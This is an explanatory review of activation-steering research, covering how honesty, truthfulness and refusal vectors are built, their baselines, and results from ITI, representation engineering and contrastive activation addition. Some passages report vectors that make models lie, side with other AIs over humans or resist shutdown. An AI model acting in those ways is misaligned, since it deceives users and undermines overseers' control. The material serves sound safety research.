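# What experiments on steering language models toward honesty, morality and harmlessness have shown

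## Steering vectors and the three values they are meant to control

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it writes, without changing its weights, the fixed parameters that training produces. A researcher picks a concept such as honesty, finds a pattern in the computed numbers that goes with it, and pushes the model toward that pattern during generation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and tried the method on honesty, morality and harmlessness, among many other concepts.

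Steering vectors appeal to people working on AI safety because they take little time or computing power to make, and an operator can strengthen them, weaken them or turn them off. Retraining a model takes more time and computing power, and a user can often persuade a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt. But the researcher who builds a vector chooses its name, and a vector called "honesty" may not be closely related to honesty.

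### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the four models used in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), the list has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the list it receives and adds the update to that list rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. Anything an experimenter adds to the residual stream at layer 13 is therefore still there when the model produces its next token, unless a later layer cancels it.

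An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the dot product of the activation and the direction measures how far the point lies along that direction (its "reading" on the direction). Steering is based on the idea that some directions correspond to concepts, which is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as a sum: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the text. If activations are sums of this kind, adding more of the honesty vector should strengthen honesty and leave the other terms unchanged.

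It is unsettled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form faces counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is more likely to be true, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. On that view, "the honesty direction" is shorthand for something like "the direction at layer 15 of this model that separates these honest answers from these dishonest ones", and it may not carry over to other layers, models or questions.

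A second complication is that a model seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that steering one concept may change others, and that the effects of steering two at once may reinforce or cancel each other.

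### Building a vector from contrast pairs

Most value vectors start from contrast pairs, two inputs or answers that differ in the target concept and, ideally, in nothing else. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes a common design in which both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Zou and colleagues instead give the model the same instruction twice, once with a prompt that calls for the behaviour and once with a reference prompt that does not, and record activations across the tokens of the response. Both methods produce two sets of activations from the same layer, and any other difference between the sets also ends up in the vector. If the honest answers are also longer, politer or mostly labelled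 A, the vector will partly represent length, politeness or the letter A.

To see how the methods work, suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and three contrast pairs, each on a different topic, produce these activations.

| Pair | Dishonest answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, −5) | (12, −1) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
| 3 | (−7, 7) | (−4, 11) | (3, 4) |

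The simplest way to compute a steering vector is the difference of means, which subtracts the average of the dishonest activations from the average of the honest ones. In this example, that gives (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), a vector of length 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The honest and dishonest examples do not need to be paired, because the method uses only the average of each set. When researchers have no opposing examples, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

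Im and Li prove that, among all vectors v, the mean of the differences minimises the average squared distance between an honest activation and its dishonest partner after v is added to the dishonest one. This follows because the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, and the points here are the pair differences. The result is useful, but it covers only where the activations land, not what the model then writes.

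A second method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. For the six raw activations in the table, this is the wrong direction. The topics differ from one another far more than the honest answers differ from the dishonest ones, so PCA gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is at a right angle to the vector the researcher wants. Im and Li make this point with a similar idealised case.

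Running PCA on the pair differences removes the shared topic, but all three differences equal (3, 4), so there is no variation for PCA to find. Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference before running the analysis, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes reversing signs at random. The differences then sit at (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and PCA finds the correct line through them. It doesn't determine which way the vector should point along that line, so (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) are equally valid answers. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares average readings and flips the vector if the positive examples read lower than the negative ones. In the table, the honest answers all read 6.4 along (0.6, 0.8) and the dishonest ones all read 1.4, so the vector doesn't need flipping.

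The third recipe trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation h whether the concept is present. A logistic regression probe computes w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probe tells honest from dishonest examples, and the researcher takes w as the direction. In the toy data, w again points along (0.6, 0.8). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the two methods can give different directions on real data because the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas w depends on how all the examples are scattered and so may separate the groups better. Separating the groups well does not guarantee that w is a good direction for steering.

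A probe also does not determine the length of the vector. One convention, which Im and Li follow, sets it to the standard deviation of the activations along w. In the toy case that is 2.5, so the vector is (1.5, 2), half the length needed to move a dishonest answer to its honest partner.

Researchers can also do without contrast pairs and take a ready-made direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features.

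### Adding a vector and removing a direction

To steer, the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activation h there with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering coefficient. Most studies do this at every token the model generates, though some restrict the edit to certain tokens. Take a new activation h = (5, 0) in the toy model, with v = (3, 4). Its reading on the honesty direction is 3, which lies between the dishonest examples at 1.4 and the honest ones at 6.4. With α = 1 it becomes (8, 4) and reads 8. With α = −1 it becomes (2, −4) and reads −2.

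The same steering coefficient affects different tokens differently. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) splits the edit into a turn toward the concept's direction and a change in the activation's length. For example, if the honesty vector is (3, 4), adding it to an activation of (5, 0) reduces the activation's angle to that vector from 53 to 27 degrees and increases its length from 5 to about 8.9. Adding the same vector to (6, 8), which already points in the same direction, only increases the length, from 10 to 15.

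Coefficients are also hard to compare across models, because the typical length of an activation varies by model and layer. A coefficient of 2 may be a small push in one model or layer and a large push in another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, therefore express strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. If that length is 5, a strength of 0.2 means a push of length 1.

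Removal works differently. To delete a direction u of length one, the experimenter subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), this gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), whose reading is exactly zero. Removal has no coefficient to choose, so it is a natural test of whether a behaviour depends on the direction. However, a reading of zero is not necessarily neutral. In the toy data, the dishonest examples have a reading of 1.4, so deleting the "honesty" direction leaves this activation with a lower reading than any of the dishonest examples.

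Zou and colleagues list another operation, which adds or subtracts v depending on the sign of the activation's reading, and so moves the activation further in the direction it already leans. They also describe computing a new vector for each input. The model processes the input under two opposed prompts, and the difference between the two activations is used as the edit. This tailors the edit to the input but requires extra computation on every query.

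### Honesty, morality and harmlessness

Of the three values, honesty has the clearest definition. An honest model asserts what it believes, while a truthful model asserts only what is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether a statement is checked against the model's belief or against the world. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but untruthful. If the same model answers "Canberra" in order to mislead, its answer is true but dishonest.

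Whether language models have beliefs is contested, and experimenters use a behavioural definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They first pressure the model with a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and put evasive answers and cases with no stable belief in separate categories.

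Measuring honesty takes many queries per data point, while testing whether answers are true takes one response and an answer key, which is why so many studies that claim to measure honesty test for truthfulness instead. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI systems, partly because it requires no theory of machine belief and partly because an honesty standard might reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. But truthfulness is an imperfect measure of whether an honesty vector works. As Zou and colleagues point out, a false answer can come from a false belief or from a failure to report a true one, and only the failure to report is dishonest. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief. That seems reasonable for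 trivia questions but less so for questions about popular misconceptions, which a model may well have absorbed from its training text.

Scoring rules can also obscure what a vector controls. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark that tests whether models repeat human falsehoods, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. The benchmark therefore rates informativeness separately. An experimenter who reports only the truthfulness score could mistake an evasiveness vector for an honesty vector.

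Morality is harder to measure because it has no agreed set of correct answers. Bartoszcze and colleagues classify it with truthfulness and harmlessness as a "concept", a static property of a model, but experimenters use "morality" to mean several things: agreement with most people's verdicts on particular acts, the principles a model appeals to when it discusses a dilemma, or its conduct in a game where harming others is rewarded. Moral language is easier to measure, because one can count words such as "duty" and "unfair", or have another model rate how ethical a passage sounds, without settling what the right decision was. A vector built from moral and non-moral text will very probably raise the count of moral words, but it may not change any decisions. A model can write three paragraphs on fairness and then recommend the unfair option, while a moral answer such as "no, return the money"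 contains hardly any moral language.

A harmless model neither gives people help that lets them do damage nor does damage by its own actions. Judging this can take an expert, who has to decide whether a set of instructions would work. Refusal is far easier to detect, sometimes by a search for phrases like "I can't help with that", but refusal and harmlessness do not always go together. A model may refuse a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. It may also apologize and then supply a dangerous recipe anyway, or comply with a dangerous request but give instructions that do not work.

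### What a steering study has to show

A reader of any steering experiment needs to answer three questions, and answering one well does not settle the others.

To test whether steering changed a behaviour, researchers measure the difference between the steered and unsteered model on the same prompts. For multiple-choice questions, Raj takes the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and for the opposite answer, converts them into two probabilities that sum to one, and averages over questions. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) treats the likelihoods of matching and opposing answers separately, to show whether a vector made the wanted answer more likely or only made the unwanted one less likely.

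Because steering directions overlap, steering one behaviour very likely changes something else too, such as general knowledge, fluency or a neighbouring behaviour. One way to limit these side effects is to decide beforehand how much loss to accept. Raj permits a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three general ability tests, picks the coefficient that moves the behaviour most within that limit, and then freezes the setting and tests it again on fresh questions. The limit protects only the abilities that are tested.

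The hardest of the three questions is whether the named value caused the change, which is easy to confuse with whether steering worked. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a representation that exists in a model and one that the model uses. A probe can show that honest and dishonest examples differ at some layer, yet later layers may not use that difference to produce the output. Zou and colleagues treat a probe's accuracy as evidence of correlation only, and ask for experiments that stimulate the direction, remove it, or remove it and then restore it. Steering provides causal evidence, but only that the vector affects the behaviour. The vector might be working through caution, formality or a readiness to follow instructions, any of which could raise an honesty score. Wu, Zhao and Chen set a stricter condition, requiring that the vector favour its target over a control concept, that the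 control concept's own vector reverse the effect, and that random vectors produce no such effect.

Answering these questions depends largely on three baselines. The first is the unsteered model, which is needed to measure any change and also shows how far a score can move. On the deception-pressure prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the unsteered scores are already close to zero, so a vector meant to lower them can barely do so.

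The next control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. Any large enough disturbance may change a model's usual answers, and if a random vector moves the honesty score as far as the honesty vector does, the honesty vector's content does not explain the change. One random vector is not enough, because a random direction can have behavioural effects of its own, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, each scaled to the length of the steering vector. Raj adds two stricter controls. The first is a vector built from the same examples with the positive and negative labels shuffled, which keeps the quirks of the data but removes the concept. The second uses vectors that change the model's output outside the target behaviour by as much as the steering vector does.

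The last baseline is a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the usual construction, which puts a sentence requesting the concept before the original instruction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods directly with prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting needs no access to a model's internals, so there is little practical reason to use a vector that only matches it, though the vector may still help explain how the model works. The comparison also matters for understanding why a vector works, because one built from prompts that ask for honesty and dishonesty may be little more than the request in another form. Outperforming a single hastily written prompt is weak evidence for steering, since the strength of the baseline depends on the prompt's wording.

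## First demonstrations on multiple-choice tests

Most later work on value vectors builds on four papers from 2023. Their methods differ in how researchers make the vector and where they add it. Much of their evidence on values comes from multiple-choice tests, in which the experimenter writes the possible answers and measures the probability the model assigns to each. The vectors usually moved those probabilities in the intended direction, but prompting and fine-tuning often did as well or better.

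### Steering with one pair of prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a method called activation addition, which makes each vector from a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the shorter prompt with spaces, ran both through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at its first token. Editing only these opening tokens still affects the rest of the text because the model uses earlier tokens to compute later ones.

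Turner and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model finished "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A "weddings" vector, added at the best layer, put wedding words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

The experiments did not include an honesty vector. The closest was a vector made by subtracting the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". With this vector added, GPT-2-XL directed people who wanted to see the tower to the Vatican. The vector changed what the model asserted, but it may have done so only by making text about Rome more likely.

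The quantitative tests covered toxicity and sentiment. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a love-hate vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112. It also raised the share of negative film reviews that the model continued in a positive tone from 44.5% to 56.4%, though the text became less fluent. Prompting was a weak baseline because it did worse than the unprompted model on both tests, with a toxicity score of 0.200 and positive continuations for 36.5% of the reviews. Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they wanted to compare only lightweight methods.

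The researchers also tested whether a steering vector has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. When they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, GPT-2-XL predicted wedding sentences about as well as it did with the vector. But the extra word raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 13% on unrelated sentences, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This is decent evidence that the two work differently, at least for weddings. The method was fragile, however. The "Love" vector failed when they subtracted a blank prompt instead of "Hate", and a weddings vector with a coefficient of 100 made the model write broken sentences. The published examples were the most compelling of three attempts each.

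### Finding and shifting the attention heads that track truth

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) aimed directly at making answers truthful. It started from a result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A probe on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. The comparison favours the probe, which only has to judge whether a given answer is true and would score 50% by guessing. Still, the gap suggests that the model computes something about truth that its answers do not reflect.

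Li and colleagues looked for that information in the attention heads, the components of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds its own output to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

"Inference-Time Intervention" first split TruthfulQA's 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. It recorded the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B at the last token of each pair, then trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the data to tell true pairs from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance on the remaining fifth, but the best, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the pairs correctly.

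They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top K, leaving the others alone. For LLaMA-7B they settled on K = 48. For each chosen head, they took θ, the direction of the difference of means between true and false answers, and measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. While the model writes, the method replaces the head's output x at every token with

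x′ = x + ασθ

where α sets the strength. Scaling by σ adapts the push to the range in which each head normally operates. If α is 15, a head with a spread of 0.2 moves by 3, and a head with a spread of 0.05 moves by 0.75. Because the shift is the same for every token, an engineer can write it permanently into the model's parameters, and steering then adds no computation.

The model tolerates a shift of 15 standard deviations because only some heads receive it. Shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's score on Li and colleagues' main measure (31.2%, against 30.5% unsteered), so disturbance alone does not explain the effect of the truth directions. Steering along the difference of means raised the score to 42.3%, while steering along the probe's weights raised it to only 34.8%. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they steered Llama 2 13B Chat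 toward scenarios that people would prefer. Logistic regression gave the direction that best distinguished the scenarios, but steering along it changed the output little or not at all.

The table gives the main results in percentages. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. The combined score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. For multiple choice, the model gets a point if it assigns the highest probability to a true answer.

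| Model and method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| with fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| with example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| with steering | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| with example answers and steering | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| with steering | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
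| with steering | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The steering vectors for these two models came from half of the benchmark and the LLaMA-7B vector from 5% of it, so the gains are not directly comparable. On LLaMA-7B, steering did better than fine-tuning but worse than a prompt with a few worked examples. Steering also raised the share of true written answers by more than 17 points but barely changed multiple-choice accuracy.

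Steering also made answers less informative. Vicuna's share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers, fell from about 93% to about 84%. As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength α, the combined score rose and then fell, while the model replied "I have no comment" more often. They offer no theory for the best α and leave the choice to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or about getting an answer.

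The prompt probably contributed to this. Li and colleagues followed standard practice for the benchmark by instructing the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Steering may therefore have worked partly by making the model follow these instructions more closely.

On 22 questions about superstitions, steering turned 8 false answers into true ones and no true answers into false ones. When asked what happens if you walk under a ladder, the model changed its answer from "You will have bad luck" to "Nothing happens". On 17 questions about weather, steering corrected 5 answers and made 1 true answer false, while 10 stayed false. In one of those 10, the model first said that it never stops raining in the rain forest, and with steering said that it never stops raining in the desert. A vector that made the model more inclined to deny things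 could explain the gains on superstitions, but it would not easily explain the whole result, because Li and colleagues found gains across most of the benchmark's categories.

They also tested the LLaMA-7B vector on trivia questions outside TruthfulQA, where the model had to choose between the correct answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts.

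### Honesty vectors in representation engineering

Zou and colleagues built their honesty direction by telling a chat model to be honest or dishonest while it processed true statements. The direction separated honest from dishonest runs with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. In demonstrations on chosen prompts, adding it made a model name the world's highest mountain correctly even though it had been told to lie, and subtracting it made an honest model say that the highest mountain was in the United States.

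Zou and colleagues tested steering on TruthfulQA's hardest multiple-choice format, in which only one answer is correct. They made vectors from the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", along with ordinary instructions unrelated to the benchmark. A fixed vector raised the score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% and that of the 13B version from 35.9% to 42.4%. Their variant of activation addition did slightly worse than the fixed vector on both models.

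Using the same two prompts to compute a new vector for each question raised the scores much more, to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times the computation. To avoid the extra computation, Zou and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to reproduce the effect, which gave 42.3% and 47.5%. They report that prompting the model to be truthful did not raise its accuracy, so the per-question vector has an effect that the prompt alone does not.

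Zou and colleagues interpret the unsteered model's low scores mainly as dishonesty, because a direction read from its activations picks the right answer far more often than the model does. That inference is doubtful because the standard test scores a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as text, and a popular myth may be probable because people repeat it often. When Zou and colleagues instead asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was, the 13B model scored 50.3% without steering, well above the 42.4% it reached with the fixed honesty vector. The 7B model barely improved, from 31.0% to 32.2%. Much of the apparent dishonesty, at least in the larger model, therefore depends on how the question is asked.

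In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) made a new honesty vector for Llama 2 13B Chat from the same kind of true and false statements. Steering with it had little effect on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and superstitions. Ackerman also collected free-text answers to 20 morally ambiguous questions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the more honest answer in each pair. They preferred the steered answers on 50% and 60% of the questions and the unsteered ones on 20%, but with so few questions this difference is too uncertain to rely on. Steering toward dishonesty worked much better. The judges found the unsteered model more honest on 85% and 80% of the questions. This may be because the model had already been trained to be honest, which left less room to improve its honesty than to reduce it. When Ackerman trained the honesty vector into the model's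 weights, the improvement over the original model became statistically significant.

### Seven behaviours on A/B questions

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single prompt pair with 290 to 1,000 pairs for each behaviour. The prompts in each pair differ only in the final answer letter. The researchers took the difference in mean activations at that letter and added it at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise from any one pair.

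The letters A and B produce different activations, so Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the activations also separated by behaviour. They did, starting about a third of the way through the model, and for refusal in the 7B model the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. Steering worked best a little later, around layer 13 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 new questions. The vectors are applied at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1 or −1. The prompt is a short system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the behaviour.

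| Behaviour and what a high score means | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination: siding with other AIs over humans | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility: accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination: accepting or inventing falsehoods | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
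| Myopic reward: preferring rewards now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct: accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal: declining the request | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector alone scored higher than the prompt alone on four behaviours and lower on myopic reward, sycophancy and refusal. Using both gave the best results except on sycophancy and refusal, where adding the vector to the prompt lowered the score. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts but acknowledge that better ones might close the gap.

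The name "survival instinct" is misleading, and anyone who relied on it would steer in the wrong direction. The vector made the model more likely to accept being switched off, and the system prompt for the behaviour described the model as happy to be turned off or destroyed.

None of the seven vectors directly targets honesty or morality, though refusal is close to harmlessness and sycophancy is related to honesty. Panickssery and colleagues reasoned that a sycophantic model would repeat the misconceptions it predicts a user holds, so they tested the sycophancy vector on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. The effects were small but in the expected direction. Subtracting the vector from the 13B model raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the probability to 0.57.

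Fine-tuning worked better than steering on A/B questions. Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on the same data gave the matching answer a higher probability than the steered model did on every behaviour except sycophancy. For hallucination, the probabilities were 1.00 with fine-tuning and 0.90 with steering. Training took about ten minutes on two graphics processors, compared with five minutes on one to make a vector, and Panickssery and colleagues did not try to optimise it.

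### What a forced choice can and cannot show

Multiple-choice questions are a good way to test whether steering changes a model's answers. The steered and unsteered runs use the same question, answer options and model weights, so any change in the probability of an answer is caused by the steering.

Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to what a steered model writes, since they can overstate or understate a vector's effect. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from 0 to 10, and at a coefficient of 1 the ratings did not always agree with the A/B results. In the 7B model, the probability of the refusing answer was 0.42 with the refusal vector subtracted, 0.74 unsteered and 0.89 with the vector added, but the free-text refusal ratings were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the A/B probability from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the free-text rating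 from 0.58 to 1.26. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the steered LLaMA-7B also wrote more true answers without choosing more of them on multiple-choice questions.

A multiple-choice test also can't show that a model reports its beliefs. If a model believes a myth and steering pushes it to select the correct answer, its truthfulness score rises while it becomes less honest. Detecting this requires a separate check of the model's beliefs, like the one in the MASK benchmark.

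Later experiments still used the difference of means, but computed it from datasets instead of single prompt pairs. Contrastive activation addition adds the resulting vector to the residual stream, so it needs no search for attention heads. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the refusal experiment to the 70B model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises adding a vector because this ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows. The same vector shifts a model that is about to refuse as much as one that is about to comply, so a given coefficient does not correspond to a fixed amount of refusal.

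## Retests on new prompts, other wordings and free text

Early demonstrations mostly reported averages over questions similar to those used to build the steering vectors. Later researchers measured the effect of the same methods on each question separately and changed the prompts and answer formats. Steering still worked on average for most behaviours, but it pushed the model the wrong way on many individual inputs, and some effects disappeared outside the original test.

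### The effect on each input

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of two-option questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Only a few sets concern values. One comes from TruthfulQA, and others test whether a model subscribes to utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) or deontology (judging them by duties). Another tests whether it would accept a goal that made it more helpful, honest and harmless. Most of the rest cover traits such as political views, religious belief, an interest in music and a desire for wealth.

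Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each question, they subtract the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They do this at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line through the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. For example, if the line rises from 0.5 at a coefficient of −1 to 2.5 at a coefficient of 1, it rises by 1 per unit of steering, so the steerability is 1. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the behaviour.

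Tan and colleagues also calculated this slope for each input. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative steerability. On questions about preferring immediate rewards, the inputs' slopes formed two separate clusters. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of this kind. Compared with no steering, a coefficient of 1 moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

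An average hides the inputs that a vector steers the wrong way. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average still rises by 1.1. A push in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, since a model whose logit difference falls from 5 to 4 still gives the same one. The share of inputs steered the wrong way therefore shows how erratic a vector is, but overstates how often steering makes the model's answers worse. These inputs are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an honesty vector as a safeguard, because they can't tell from the average which answers it makes less honest.

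### What makes an effect shallow

A steering effect is shallow if it disappears when a researcher tests the same behaviour with a different prompt wording, answer format, answer length or system prompt. To show that the effect has disappeared, the researcher has to compare the steered and unsteered models under the new conditions, because those conditions may have lowered both models' scores.

### New wording

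*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure. The researchers built steering vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from the same family of model-written questions that Tan and colleagues used. Their targets included the "Big Five" personality traits, political bias, honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking. Moderate steering worked on held-out questions from that family. They then created 540 new questions designed to resemble what a deployed model might face, half of them choices between two options and half open-ended. A language model rated each answer for the target behaviour and for coherence. On these questions the vectors made no obvious difference, except for a possible faint signal at low strengths.

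The new questions differed from the old ones in format as well as wording, so the failure may not be due to wording alone. The main results are averages over all the behaviours, so they can't show whether the honesty vector did better or worse than the others.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, made smaller changes to the prompts. They chose one coefficient for each steering method on ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed while they added a role description, reworded the template around the question, or encoded the text in Base64, which rewrites it as letters, digits and symbols. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 7B Chat gave to the target answer for two behaviours related to honesty and harmlessness.

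| Behaviour and method | Unsteered, ordinary prompt | Steered, ordinary prompt | Steered, role added | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, contrastive activation addition | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, inference-time intervention | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, contrastive activation addition | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
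| Refusal, inference-time intervention | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

With a role or a new template, the hallucination scores fell part of the way back toward the unsteered level, while the refusal scores changed little. Across four models, two methods and both behaviours, every Base64 score lies between 0.46 and 0.51, as one would expect if the models could not read the question and guessed. It is therefore doubtful that the Base64 results are the most consistent sign that steering is brittle, as Ding and colleagues claim. Their measure divides the steered model's score on the altered prompt by its score on the ordinary one, so it cannot separate a failure of steering from a failure to understand the prompt.

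Ding and colleagues also set pass marks for control on ordinary prompts, for general ability and for the worst score on altered prompts. All eight combinations of model and method that they report for refusal failed the control test. Steering still raised the refusal score in every case, so the result depends heavily on where they set the pass marks.

Results for other traits are mixed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built vectors from English examples for concepts in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often still appeared in the answers, though the answers lost more relevance and fluency than in English. Writing style transferred less well. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing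 preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or rhetorical questions. They built and tuned the vectors on short questions like "Describe the benefits of regular exercise" and then tested them on writing summaries and emails.

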